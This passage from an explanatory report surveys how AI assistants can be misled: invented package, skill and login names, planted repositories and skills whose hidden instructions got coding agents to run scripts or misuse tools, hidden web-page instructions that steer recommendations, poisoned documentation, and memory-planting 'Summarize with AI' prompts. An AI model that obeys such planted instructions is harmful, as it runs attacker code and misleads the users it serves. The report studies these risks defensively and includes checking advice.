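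The 92.4% covers recent projects that the researchers took from GitHub's list of trending ones, so it is not a rate for GitHub as a whole. It also overstates what an attacker could exploit, because many of the wrong answers named an existing owner unrelated to the project, and nobody else can register that owner's name. Among the answers about recent projects, 27% gave an owner's name that anyone could register, and this share ranged from 2.8% to 58% by project.

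The paper gives two maximums for how often models produced wrong repository addresses, 85% in the abstract and 100% in the introduction. Its detailed results support the higher figure for individual pairs of a model and a project. In 53 of the 60 pairs involving a recent project, the model never produced the correct owner. Neither maximum measures completed attacks.

### From a wrong address to a completed attack

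To test an attack from start to finish, the researchers registered the wrong address that models most often gave for another popular project. They then asked six coding assistants to copy the project by name. They counted an attack as complete if the assistant fetched the planted repository and then followed hostile instructions in its files. Some of these instructions were meant to make the assistant run a script, and others to make it misuse its own tools.

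| Assistant and model | Aim | Fetched the planted repository | Attack completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Run a script | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.2 Codex | Misuse tools | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | Run a script | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI 0.24.5, Gemini 2.5 | Run a script | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI 0.25.0, Gemini 2.5 | Misuse tools | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
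| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | Run a script | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | Run a script | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | Run a script | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The completion rates range from 20% to 65%, and the pooled rate is 34% (55 of 160). Each row has only 20 trials, so its rate is imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for 4 successes in 20 is about 6% to 44%. The rows also differ in assistant, model and aim all at once, so they can't show which assistant is safest.

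The choice of project favoured the attacker. When the researchers asked six models directly, five gave the registered wrong address 76% to 87% of the time. Few of the ten other recent projects had one wrong address that so many models gave. A user who gave the assistant the project's full address would have avoided this problem.

In a separate set of runs, Cursor CLI gave the correct address in 93.4% of answers when it searched the web first and in 0.9% when it did not. Whether it searched depended on the model and on how the user phrased the request. After fetching the planted files, some assistants read them unprompted, while others did so only after a harmless follow-up, such as a question about how to run the project.

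Spira and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of the last step of the test. According to the main text, they briefly put the hostile instructions in the public repository. According to the ethics section, the public copy was always harmless, and they added the instructions to the downloaded files on their own machine. If the second account is correct, a completion rate combines two steps that the researchers tested one after the other, and GitHub's checks for malicious content had nothing to detect.

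### Skills that resolve to unregistered names

A skill on ClawHub has a display name for people and a registered name, and the two can differ. When a user asks for a skill by its display name, the assistant has to find the registered one.

Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install each of 14 skills ten times. In 127 of the 140 trials (90.7%), it chose an unregistered name. In the other 13, it found the right skill. They also compared four models on ClawHub's second-most-downloaded skill, which had 212,000 installations. The models didn't find the right skill in any of the 40 trials, and in 38 they chose the same unregistered name.

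These rates are high partly because the researchers chose the 14 skills to fit two naming patterns that had misled OpenClaw in preliminary tests. ClawHub had more than 56,000 skills at the time, and the tests do not show what share of them have this problem. The researchers also trace some of the errors to ClawHub's installation instructions, which the assistant reads before each install. Revising those instructions could change the results without any change to the models.

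The tests of complete attacks covered OpenClaw with three models, and the related assistants ZeroClaw and NanoClaw with one model each. Success rates ranged from 40% to 100%, and seven of the ten combinations of assistant, model and attacker's aim reached 100%. The researchers ran each trial by hand, so they did only ten per combination, and ten successes in ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. The lowest rate, 40%, was for GPT-5.4 Codex on OpenClaw. It was the only model that fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them, and it sometimes refused to continue.

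The researchers published only harmless copies of the original skills on ClawHub, and later removed them. They tested the malicious versions on their own machine. The success rates therefore describe what the assistants do once a malicious skill is on the marketplace, and leave out the chance that ClawHub's checks would catch it first. Spira and colleagues say that other researchers have bypassed such checks with simple techniques.

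The "botnets" in the title (networks of hijacked computers under one attacker's control) are also a projection. The researchers attacked only their own machines. They infer the scale from how popular the projects and skills are, and from the finding that different models often make the same mistake.

### Who is responsible

Spira and colleagues reported their findings to the companies involved, most of which treated the problem as outside their responsibility. GitHub said that creating repositories under available names is expected behaviour, and that the risk comes from models and agents. Anthropic said the report concerned model output in other companies' applications, which its reward programme for security bugs does not cover. Cursor's programme excludes prompt injection. Google filed a bug for its product team to evaluate, and Cline said it would consider warnings or other safeguards.

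OpenClaw closed the report on the grounds that its security policy treats a skill as trusted once a user has installed it. That policy makes sense if the user picked the skill, but in these trials the assistant substituted a different skill for the one the user had asked for.

Several of these replies were decisions about whether a report qualified for a reward, so they are weak evidence of how serious the companies think the risk is. But they suggest that someone deploying an assistant shouldn't assume the model's developer, the application's maker or the marketplace is already handling it.

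### Do criminals already do this?

Schneier expects attackers to exploit names like those in the llms.txt study. Eriksen calls `react-codeshift` "a real case of slopsquatting in practice, not just speculation". A model invented that name and people spread it, but the only person known to have registered it was Eriksen, who did so to keep attackers away.

In a case of criminal slopsquatting, a model must have invented the name before anyone owned it, and whoever then registered it must have intended harm. Public evidence of both in a single case is hard to find.

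The closest candidate involves Clerk, which makes login software for web developers. The Pandex researchers found that Clerk's own instruction file for agents contained a command for a package that Clerk had not published. Someone else had published the package, and it was malicious, according to 三村 (2026) in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*, a Japanese report on the study.

A matching package appears in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), dated 24 July, describes an npm package with a Clerk-related name and no working code as a "reconnaissance probe". During installation, the package sent the user's name, the machine's name, the current folder and the time to an anonymous server.

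A criminal might publish such a probe to find out which companies would install the package, then replace it with something worse, but a researcher might publish nearly the same thing to prove a weakness and claim a reward. Lanyado's 2023 package also sent back the machine's name, and Pandex's packages reported to a server. The publisher of the Clerk package is unknown, so there is no proof of a crime. There is also no public evidence that a model invented the name, and a person could have written it into Clerk's file by mistake.

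A package listed as malicious in such a database may be a researcher's experiment rather than an attack. One of the two analyses behind the OSV entry flagged the package because it runs commands associated with malicious behaviour, and a test package could be flagged for the same reason. Counts of malicious packages with invented names may therefore include some experiments.

Other packages were clearly malicious but had no apparent link to invented names. OSV's *MAL-2026-3648* (2026) describes three npm packages, published by one account, that installed a hidden program on the user's machine and set Claude Code to run the program whenever it opened the affected project. The attacker was plainly targeting people who use coding agents, but nothing in the description suggests that a model had invented the packages' names. The account's name, "superbase", closely resembles that of Supabase,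 a database company, so this may have been ordinary impersonation.

The evidence from ClawHub has the same gap. Spira and colleagues cite a security company's finding of 824 malicious skills there, which shows that criminals can get skills onto the marketplace. But a malicious skill can attract users through its description or its position in search results without having a name that an assistant would invent.

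During its test, Claude published a package containing malicious code on PyPI, under the name of a nonexistent package mentioned in a document. But no criminal was involved, and the published account does not link the package's 15 downloads to any assistant's recommendation.

None of these cases meets both conditions, but that is only weak evidence that criminals have not exploited invented names. Malware reports describe what a package does but seldom how its victims found the name. An analyst who saw only a package's name and code could easily classify it as a typosquat even if an assistant had recommended it. The OSV entry for the Clerk-related package calls it a typosquat, although anyone following Clerk's file would have typed the name exactly as written.

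Researchers could look for hidden cases by comparing the names of known malicious packages with names that models had invented earlier. They could start with the 25 names in Churilov's data that somebody registered after models had invented them. The registration dates do not show whether the owners were criminals, researchers protecting the names, or developers who happened to choose the same ones.

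## Checking web addresses, contact details and shell commands

Most people never install a package, but many ask an assistant where to log in, which number to call or how to free up space on a computer. A wrong answer can lead them to reveal a password, lose their savings or give an attacker control of the computer. Researchers have measured how often assistants give bad web addresses, but public evidence on false phone numbers and harmful commands comes mostly from individual cases.

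### Login addresses that models invent

In 2025 Netcraft, a company that finds and removes phishing sites, asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The prompts resembled ordinary requests, such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* does not give the number of prompts. The answers contained 131 different hostnames (names such as `login.example.com`) on 97 domains.

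The brands controlled 64 of those domains (66%). Another 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or empty, and 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses.

Netcraft's figures count each domain once, however often the models gave it, so they don't support its inference that more than one in three users could land on the wrong site. If a model gave a bank's real address 99 times and an invented one once, the invented one would make up half of the domains but 1% of the answers. None of the 33 wrong domains was a working scam site, but somebody could register one of the unclaimed names and set up a scam there.

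Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, collected far more addresses. Two low-cost models from 2025 produced 2.1 million different addresses in response to 685,339 prompts about 913 brands. The researchers wrote the prompts to make the models invent addresses, so ordinary users would see fewer invented ones.

About 37% of the addresses led nowhere, but an attacker couldn't use most of these. Half of the dead addresses were wrong pages on real domains, and another 39.5% were invented subdomains, which only the owner of the main domain can normally create. The model had invented the domain itself in the remaining 10.8%, roughly 87,600 addresses, or about 4% of all the addresses. Unit 42 also gives a headline figure of about 250,000 unregistered domains, which is hard to reconcile with this breakdown, since 87,600 addresses can't contain more than 87,600 domains.

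*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) found nonexistent domains at rates of 1.67% to 3.35% in code from four models of the GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 generation. Some of these domains had once been real. One had expired and was for sale, though the JavaScript package it had belonged to still had 433 downloads a week.

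Unit 42 then watched for new registrations. Criminals registered one of the domains 23 days after the models had produced it and used it to imitate a national postal service's online marketplace. They registered another after 51 days and used it to distribute a malicious Android app. In both cases, a model produced the name before someone registered it with clearly harmful intent. Nobody has yet shown this happening with an invented package name.

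But there is no evidence that the criminals got the names from a model, or that an assistant sent them any victims. Several of the names in Unit 42's examples combine a brand with an ordinary word such as "login" or "business", and phishers were using such names long before chatbots existed. A watch list this long would include some of them by chance. In one case, a criminal had registered the name 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it.

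### AI search and working scam sites

An assistant that searches the web has less need to invent an address, but it can pass on a scam site from the search results. In June 2026 Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retail brands. According to Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, the 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links, of which 0.28% were malicious. About 49 answers (1.7%) contained at least one malicious link, and Perplexity returned the most. In one Copilot answer, the first link led to a phishing page that imitated the bank Wells Fargo.

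The 34% and 1.7% figures measure different things, so the drop does not show an improvement. In 2025, the brand did not control 34% of the distinct domains, and none of those was a working scam site. In 2026, 1.7% of answers linked to a site that an attacker was already running. Netcraft also found in 2025 that models did worse on credit unions and regional banks than on global brands, so customers of a small bank may face a higher rate than 1.7%.

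Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, reported much higher rates for older products. They took 100 harmful sites, mostly from lists compiled in 2024, had a model extract five keywords from each, and entered each set into seven AI search engines. In 34% of the 700 answers, the engine cited a harmful site in the text, and in 169 answers (24%) it did so without a warning. That share ranged from 10% for Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, to 41% for Grok.

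Counts by Luo and colleagues show little overall difference between natural questions and lists of keywords, although the researchers conclude that natural questions are generally safer. The engines cited a harmful site without warning in 165 answers to natural questions. ChatGPT Search gave 12 such answers to keywords and 5 to natural questions, while the Chinese assistant Kimi gave 32 to keywords and 40 to natural questions.

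The choice of queries probably explains much of the gap between this 24% and Netcraft's 1.7%. Luo and colleagues took their keywords from the harmful pages, which made those pages easy to find, while Netcraft asked about famous brands with well-established sites. The companies have also replaced the models behind these search engines, so the rates and the ranking of products are now out of date. Netcraft's 2026 figure is the better guide for login pages of large brands.

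People also ask assistants where to download software. In May 2026 Microsoft warned that users "may have been directed to malicious domains" through chatbots, according to OC3D's *AI chatbots help Cryptojackers target PC gamers with malicious downloads*. TechRadar's *Threat actors are adapting social engineering and monetization strategies* described the warning more firmly, saying that chatbots had recommended fake sites for PC utilities such as HWMonitor. The downloads gave attackers remote access to the computer. Microsoft also found that records from VirusTotal, a service that scans files and addresses, listed chatbots as a possible source of visits to these sites. This suggests that some users followed such links, but doesn't show how many.

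### Malicious links inside generated code

A harmful address can also appear in a program, where the user may never read it. In November 2024 a man asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency on a trading platform that had no official interface for such scripts. ChatGPT's code sent his private key, which gives control of a cryptocurrency wallet, to an address run by scammers. The script didn't work at first, and he spent several rounds fixing it with ChatGPT. Within 30 minutes of running the final version, he had lost about $2,500.

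*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) treats this case as an example of scam material that a model learned in training. Luo and colleagues attribute the code to ChatGPT Search, in which case the address could have come from a web page. Either source is possible, because Netcraft found that the scammers had promoted their fake interface in blog tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories.

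Chen and colleagues tested whether models give such addresses without searching. They started from 28,570 known scam pages that were still online and had language models write about 265,000 ordinary programming requests related to these pages. They gave the requests to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3, which wrote about 1.06 million programs. They then ran every address through three automatic checkers and counted a program as malicious if any checker flagged an address in it.

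On average, 4.24% of the programs were malicious. Every request was based on the subject of a scam page, often cryptocurrency, so this isn't the rate for everyday programming. The result also depends on the checkers, which can flag a harmless address or miss a new scam.

Chen and colleagues then selected 1,377 requests that had drawn malicious code from all four models and tried them on seven models from 2025.

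| Model | Malicious, share of all requests | Blocked by a content filter | Malicious, share of completed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

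Gemini 2.5 Pro came first largely because its filter blocked many requests. Among completed programs, the difference between it and GPT-5 could be due to chance. About a quarter of the requests named a scam address or domain. The results change little without those requests, and the rates are then 13.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 48.8% for DeepSeek.

Chen and colleagues describe these as stress-test results. Four models had already failed on these requests, so the rates don't measure how often a typical developer receives a malicious link and can't meaningfully be compared with the earlier 4.24%. An earlier version of the study had 1,559 requests and rates of 12.7% to 43.8%. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) still gives those figures. Newer models have since replaced all seven in the table, so it can't show which current model is safest.

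General safety filters caught few of the 3,452 malicious programs. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. Such filters look for harmful content, and a program that contacts a scam site can look much like one that contacts a real service. GPT-4o's rate of malicious programs fell from 50.0% to 29.4% when it could search the web and was told to check each address.

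### False phone numbers in AI summaries

Google shows a summary called an AI Overview above many of its search results. Scammers post false customer-service numbers on small forums, blogs and review sites, and the summary can include them, according to Gizbot.

Several users reported such numbers in 2025. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a person who searched for the phone number of Swiggy, an Indian delivery company. Whoever answered asked the caller to share their screen and accept a request for money. Swiggy's grocery service, Instamart, had no telephone support. Alex Rivlin, a business owner, searched for the cruise line Royal Caribbean's number and reached someone who wanted his credit card details. Scammers had used the same number to pose as Disney's and Princess's cruise lines.

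Slashdot's *Google's AI Overviews Led Users Astray* reports that Google said it was "aware" of the problem and had "taken action" against the numbers identified. Removing known numbers does not stop scammers from posting new ones, and WIRED was still warning about scam numbers in March 2026, according to Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026). OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also lists OpenAI's systems as affected. An AI wrote the entry's summary, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI.

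Nobody has published a rate for how often AI assistants give fraudulent phone numbers. But the marketing agency Seer Interactive found that Gemini gave accurate numbers 89% of the time and ChatGPT 68% (*AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*). The 36% in the title refers to the numbers on companies' customer-service pages. Many large companies have several genuine numbers, so a mismatch can be harmless, and even a wrong number rarely belongs to a scammer.

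### Shared chats that tell people to run a command

On 5 December 2025 the security company Huntress investigated an infected Mac. Its owner had searched Google for how to clear disk space. Two conversations, one on ChatGPT's website and one on Grok's, appeared near the top of the results and offered step-by-step help. The owner copied a command from the ChatGPT conversation into Terminal, the Mac program for typed commands. The command installed AMOS, malware that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

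Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* reports that several similar searches produced the same kind of result. It attributes the results' high placement to manipulated search rankings, while Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) attributes it to adverts.

Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* describes a similar campaign that did use adverts. People who searched for Atlas, OpenAI's new browser, saw a sponsored link to what looked like an installation guide on chatgpt.com. The guide's single command installed AMOS.

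In both campaigns, the attackers got the instructions from the chatbot themselves and used its sharing feature to publish the conversations. The victims had not asked the chatbot anything, so a more accurate model would have protected them only if it had also refused to write the instructions for the attackers.

The instructions were convincing because they were on chatgpt.com, which OpenAI does own. But as with the hacked law practice's website, knowing who owned the domain didn't tell readers who had written the page. Anyone can publish a conversation on chatgpt.com, just as anyone can share a file on Dropbox or Google Docs. The numbered steps and reassuring tone also looked like ChatGPT's usual answers, and their place near the top of Google's results made them seem more trustworthy.

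Automatic protections were of little use for similar reasons. Security tools don't flag links on trusted domains, according to The Decoder's *Attackers abuse shared ChatGPT and Claude chats to spread malware*. Gatekeeper, the Mac feature that checks downloaded applications, doesn't inspect commands users paste into Terminal.

An attentive reader could still have noticed the line above the fake Atlas guide, which described it as "a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous". Attackers have since made shared pages look less like chats. In May 2026 the security company Push Security found one that displayed a fake outage notice and urged visitors to download malware presented as a desktop app (Security Boulevard, *Threat Actors Abuse ChatGPT Chats to Host Fake Outage Page, Deliver Malware*, 2026). Push Security argues that AI tools have made installing software by typing commands seem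 normal to people who can't tell a safe command from a harmful one (Hackread, *Fake ChatGPT Desktop App Ads Used to Push Password-Stealing Malware*).

Neither Huntress nor Kaspersky reports how many victims there were. AMOS is common, accounting for almost 40% of the macOS protection updates Sophos issued in 2025, but it also spreads in many other ways.

### How to check a web address

1. **Find out who controls the address.** Look at the part before the first single slash and read it from the right. The ending, such as `.com` or `.co.uk`, and the one name before it form the registrable domain, which is the part that somebody can buy. In `login.example.com/account` it is `example.com`. A brand name further to the left proves nothing, since `example.accounts.test` belongs to whoever holds `accounts.test`.
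2. **Look for a disguise.** For a fictional company called ExampleCorp, *ClaimMirage* (2026) gives `exampel.test` as an example of a misspelling and `example-login.test` as an example of an added word. Some companies really do use added words, so these call for a further check.
3. **Reach the official site another way**, such as through an old bookmark, the company's app or the address on a bill. See whether it links to the suggested page or uses the same domain. Another link from the same answer is not an independent check, and neither is an advert.
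4. **If the domain belongs to a hosting service, find out who made the page.** In 2025 Perplexity answered a question about Wells Fargo's login page with a fake on Google Sites, where anyone can build a page. Google owned the domain, but a scammer had written the content.

Several common signs of safety are unreliable. A padlock in the browser shows that the connection is encrypted, but all 100 harmful sites in Luo and colleagues' test had the valid certificate it requires. An address checker may miss a newly opened scam site. A page's claim to be official is not evidence that it is. Luo and colleagues built two fictional sites, one posing as the official version of the other, and Perplexity accepted the impostor with all eight models they tried.

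Asking an AI search engine about a suspicious address is also unreliable. When Luo and colleagues entered harmful addresses directly, the engines cited the site without warning in 331 of 457 trials (72%). Newer products may do better, but an assistant's approval shouldn't replace the third step.

Users can check generated code by comparing the domain of every web address in it with the service's own documentation. They shouldn't run the code if the service doesn't document the interface the code uses, as in the $2,500 case, or if the code sends a wallet's private key anywhere. They should also stop if an unverified page asks for a password, a one-time code or an app download from outside the official store.

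### How to check a phone number

Users can check a phone number from an AI assistant against the one on the company's own site or app, or on the back of their bank card. If the company lists no number, the safest assumption is that it has no telephone support, as with Instamart. Searching for the suggested number is a poor test, because the results may include posts the scammer planted.

An AI summary isn't a reliable way to confirm a contact, either. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* describes one that presented the address behind a scam email as a genuine Google address.

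If the person on the phone asks to see your screen, sends a payment request or wants a password or one-time code, the safest response is to hang up. A request for card details is harder to judge, since a real company may need them for a booking. In that case, it is safer to end the call and ring back on a number from the official site.

### How to check a command

The first step is to find out who wrote the command. If it appears in a shared chat, the author is a stranger, whatever domain the chat is on. The next step is to look for the same instructions on the software maker's own site. If they aren't there, the safe choice is not to run the command.

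The user should then work out what the command downloads and from where, and check the domain of any web address in it as above. A long string of apparently random characters can hide the address, as it did in the case Huntress investigated. A user who can't tell where the command downloads from should not run it.

Some genuine installers also download a script and run it immediately, so this alone doesn't prove that a command is harmful. But the command itself shows little of what the script will do.

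Kaspersky suggests pasting an unfamiliar command into a chatbot and asking what it does and whether it is dangerous, which ChatGPT usually handles fairly well. A warning is a good reason to stop, but an answer that the command looks safe is less reliable because the chatbot may not have seen the script that the command would download.

It's safest to stop if a command asks for the computer's password and you don't fully understand why it needs it. The fake disk-cleaning instructions led to such a request, and the password gave the malware full control of the Mac.

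## Recognising content written to steer an assistant

An assistant that searches the web, reads documentation or saves notes about its user takes in text that other people wrote, sometimes to influence its answers. Accounts of this problem often confuse three practices.

Ordinary promotion describes a real product favourably in a form that is easy for an assistant to read. A false claim is a visible statement, such as an invented award, that its author hopes assistants will repeat. A hidden instruction is a form of prompt injection in which text meant for the model, not human visitors, tells it to do something, such as prefer one seller.

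Each practice calls for a different defence. A filter that looks for instructions will miss a false claim, and a fact-checker may miss an instruction because it contains nothing untrue. Manipulation can also be hard to distinguish from good practice. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, point out that some of the text that sways a model is what search engines have long encouraged website owners to write. Telling the two apart may then mean checking whether the text is true.

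### Steering the choice of a product

Search engine optimisation (SEO) aims to get a page to appear higher in search results. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) named the equivalent for AI answers "generative engine optimisation" and reported that rewriting a page could raise its visibility in those answers by up to 40%.

Nestaas and colleagues tested attacks on two public search assistants, Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They set up 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news sites, hid instructions in some of them, and asked the assistants for recommendations.

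In one test, an invented camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing Copilot recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time without hidden instructions and 59.4% of the time with them. The rate for the real cameras was 57.9%.

In another test, which used two invented cameras, Bing Copilot recommended the attacker's camera 2.5 times as often as its rival. Before the attack, Copilot had always recommended both, so the attack worked by making Copilot recommend the rival less often.

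The researchers told the assistants to search the researchers' own site, because the invented pages would not have ranked in an ordinary search. These rates therefore don't account for how hard it is to get a page into the results. A smaller test avoided that limitation. The researchers added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page that discredited other sources about the laboratory, then asked the assistants general questions about the laboratory. Both assistants often failed to cite its main website, although it was the top search result. However, the GitHub page already ranked highly for that search.

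Assistants also choose between plugins, add-ons that connect them to outside services, by reading descriptions written by the plugins' makers. Nestaas and colleagues found that changing a description could make a model up to 7.2 times as likely to choose that plugin over a comparable one. Extreme claims were enough to make a model favour a plugin, even without an instruction to choose it, so a filter that looks for instructions would have missed them.

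Competitors can copy these methods. When several rival pages carried hidden instructions, assistants recommended the products less often overall than when no page carried them, and Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything. Each seller still had a reason to attack, because a seller who didn't while rivals did fared even worse.

Nestaas and colleagues told the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was building more protections. The companies have since replaced these models, so the rates describe what was possible in 2024.

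### An invented contest

A page can also mislead an assistant without hiding anything. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his own website about an invented hot-dog-eating contest among technology journalists, naming himself the winner. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, according to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Germain had also invented traffic police famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI summary described two by name.

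Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that the test's subject was easy to dominate because Google's data showed practically no searches for it. A false claim about a popular product would have to compete with many other pages.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then published a page naming herself as the champion, but the AI answer still gave Germain's name. Germain suspects this one attempt failed because his claim had more support by then, after several blog posts and his own BBC article had repeated it. The BBC article said the claim was false, so if he is right, exposing it may have helped to spread it.

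Germain also found real cases on serious subjects, including information about a medical product that came from a fake study a company had put online. The false phone numbers in AI summaries spread in a similar way. He also cites a study of requests for the best product of some type. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. Such a ranking may be sincere, but it isn't independent. An ordinary search result shows readers whose website makes the claim, but an AI answer may give them no reason to look.

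### Why most optimisation fails and some attacks work

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found in *C-SEO Bench* that most methods of optimising documents for AI answers had no reliable benefit. They rewrote documents with several published methods and two of their own, then measured whether a model cited the rewritten document earlier in its answer. The tests used more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents on six subjects, including retail products, video games and news.

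Rewriting documents gave a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini in only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject, by the researchers' count (their table lists 60). With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method gave a significant improvement. A document's position in the search results given to the model mattered much more. For retail products, moving a document to first place improved its position in GPT-4o-mini's answer by 2.77 places on average, compared with 0.36 for the best rewriting method. The benefit of rewriting shrank as more sellers did it.

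These findings do not contradict the successful attacks, because Puerto and colleagues tested only ordinary promotion and deliberately left out malicious content. Nestaas and colleagues used hidden instructions and extreme claims, and their queries ensured that the assistants would find the pages. Germain's page had almost no competition, whereas each document in C-SEO Bench competed with several others on the same topic.

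Puerto and colleagues explain that the 40% gain from 2023 mainly reflects how many words of the answer concern a source, but an answer can discuss a product at length and still rank it last.

In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects with newer models. They invented 80 brands and published six web pages for each, all describing the same product at almost the same price. One page had the original text, and the other five each used a different rewriting strategy. If the text made no difference, each page would come first about 17% of the time. One strategy came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini.

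Several features of the test favoured that strategy:

- The researchers had improved its text using ChatGPT's own rankings of the same products, which they didn't do for the other four strategies.
- All five strategies rewrote the customer reviews as well as the product description, which an honest seller couldn't do.
- The researchers gave the assistants the web addresses, so the pages didn't have to appear in search results.

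The result also depended heavily on the model and the order of the links. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly, gave the winning strategy the worst average rank and most often ranked the original text first. On Gemini, with equal prices, the strategy came first for 82.5% of brands when the links were in random order, but for only 23.8% and 28.8% in two fixed orders. Any two of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini chose the same winning page for only 49% to 66% of brands.

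Kong and colleagues also had an automatic checker compare the numbers in each description with the product's specifications. It flagged 86 of the 400 rewritten descriptions, including all 80 from a strategy whose instructions allowed made-up statistics. Ranking flagged descriptions below the rest removed that strategy's wins. But only one description from the leading strategy was flagged, so the check barely reduced its lead. Checking numbers catches one kind of false claim and misses persuasive text without numbers.

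### What the search companies forbid

Google's spam policies cover attempts to manipulate the AI responses in its search engine. Google added this wording on 15 May 2026 to clarify that its existing rules applied to those responses, according to PPC Land (2026). The policies also ban text that visitors can't easily see and that exists only to manipulate search engines. Websites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

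The policies also ban misusing expired domains and placing content on hacked websites, so they would apply to the gambling pages on the former arts charity's domain and the casino page on the lawyer's site.

Microsoft's Bing first banned prompt injection in 2024, with a lower ranking or removal as the penalty, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024). A February 2026 rewrite of the guidelines gave prompt injection its own section. It also extended the rule on keyword stuffing to cover language engineered to trigger citations or AI responses, Search Engine Journal reports. The guidelines treat generative engine optimisation as legitimate but don't promise that it will lead to citations.

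Both companies therefore accept ordinary promotion and forbid hidden instructions. False claims are harder to police, because they may have to judge whether a visible statement is untrue or merely boastful. The rules also apply only to websites that want to appear in these search engines, not to private collections of documents.

### Planted documentation

Some coding assistants look up manuals, forum answers and example code in a stored collection. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) deliberately altered documents in such a collection to test whether this could lead an assistant to recommend a package that an attacker had chosen. In the llms.txt study, by contrast, nobody had needed to plant the install commands.

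The researchers chose 21 package names as substitutes for well-known Python, Rust and JavaScript libraries. They then planted documents promoting these names and asked models to write code. The planted documents made up between 0.02% and 2.81% of the collection, depending on the library. An attack counted as successful if the code imported the chosen package. The table gives each model's lowest and highest success rates across the package names in each language.

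| Model | Python (12 names) | Rust (5 names) | JavaScript (4 names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0–26.7% | 5.6–28.6% | 0–4.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.5–67.7% | 10.0–63.3% | 4.5–10.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0–46.7% | 10.0–67.3% | 1.3–11.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0–53.3% | 10.0–65.3% | 0–10.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0–26.7% | 5.6–46.9% | 3.8–16.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0–33.3% | 50.0–95.9% | 5.1–14.3% |

The paper's abstract gives success rates of over 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, but only 3 of the 72 Python results reached that level. Some of the rates also seem to be based on very few questions. The seaborn rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 questions for each package name.

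A small share of planted documents can be enough to steer an assistant. In a test with matplotlib, the attack's success rate began to rise once planted documents exceeded 3% of the documents that mentioned the library, or 0.01% of the whole collection. An operator who measures contamination across the whole collection could therefore overlook a serious problem with one library.

Ordinary code checks would not have revealed the attack. For three of the packages, Ye and colleagues compared the code DeepSeek V3 wrote when given clean documents with the code it wrote when given altered ones. Automatic checks for security flaws, errors and style found no statistically significant difference between the two.

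Ye and colleagues added the documents to their own collection, so the success rates don't show how easily an attacker could get documents into somebody else's. The rates also count only recommendations, and the user or an agent would still have to install the package. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons and saved memory

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant favourable notes about themselves in assistants' memories. Clicking one of these buttons opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the request for a summary that the user expects, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

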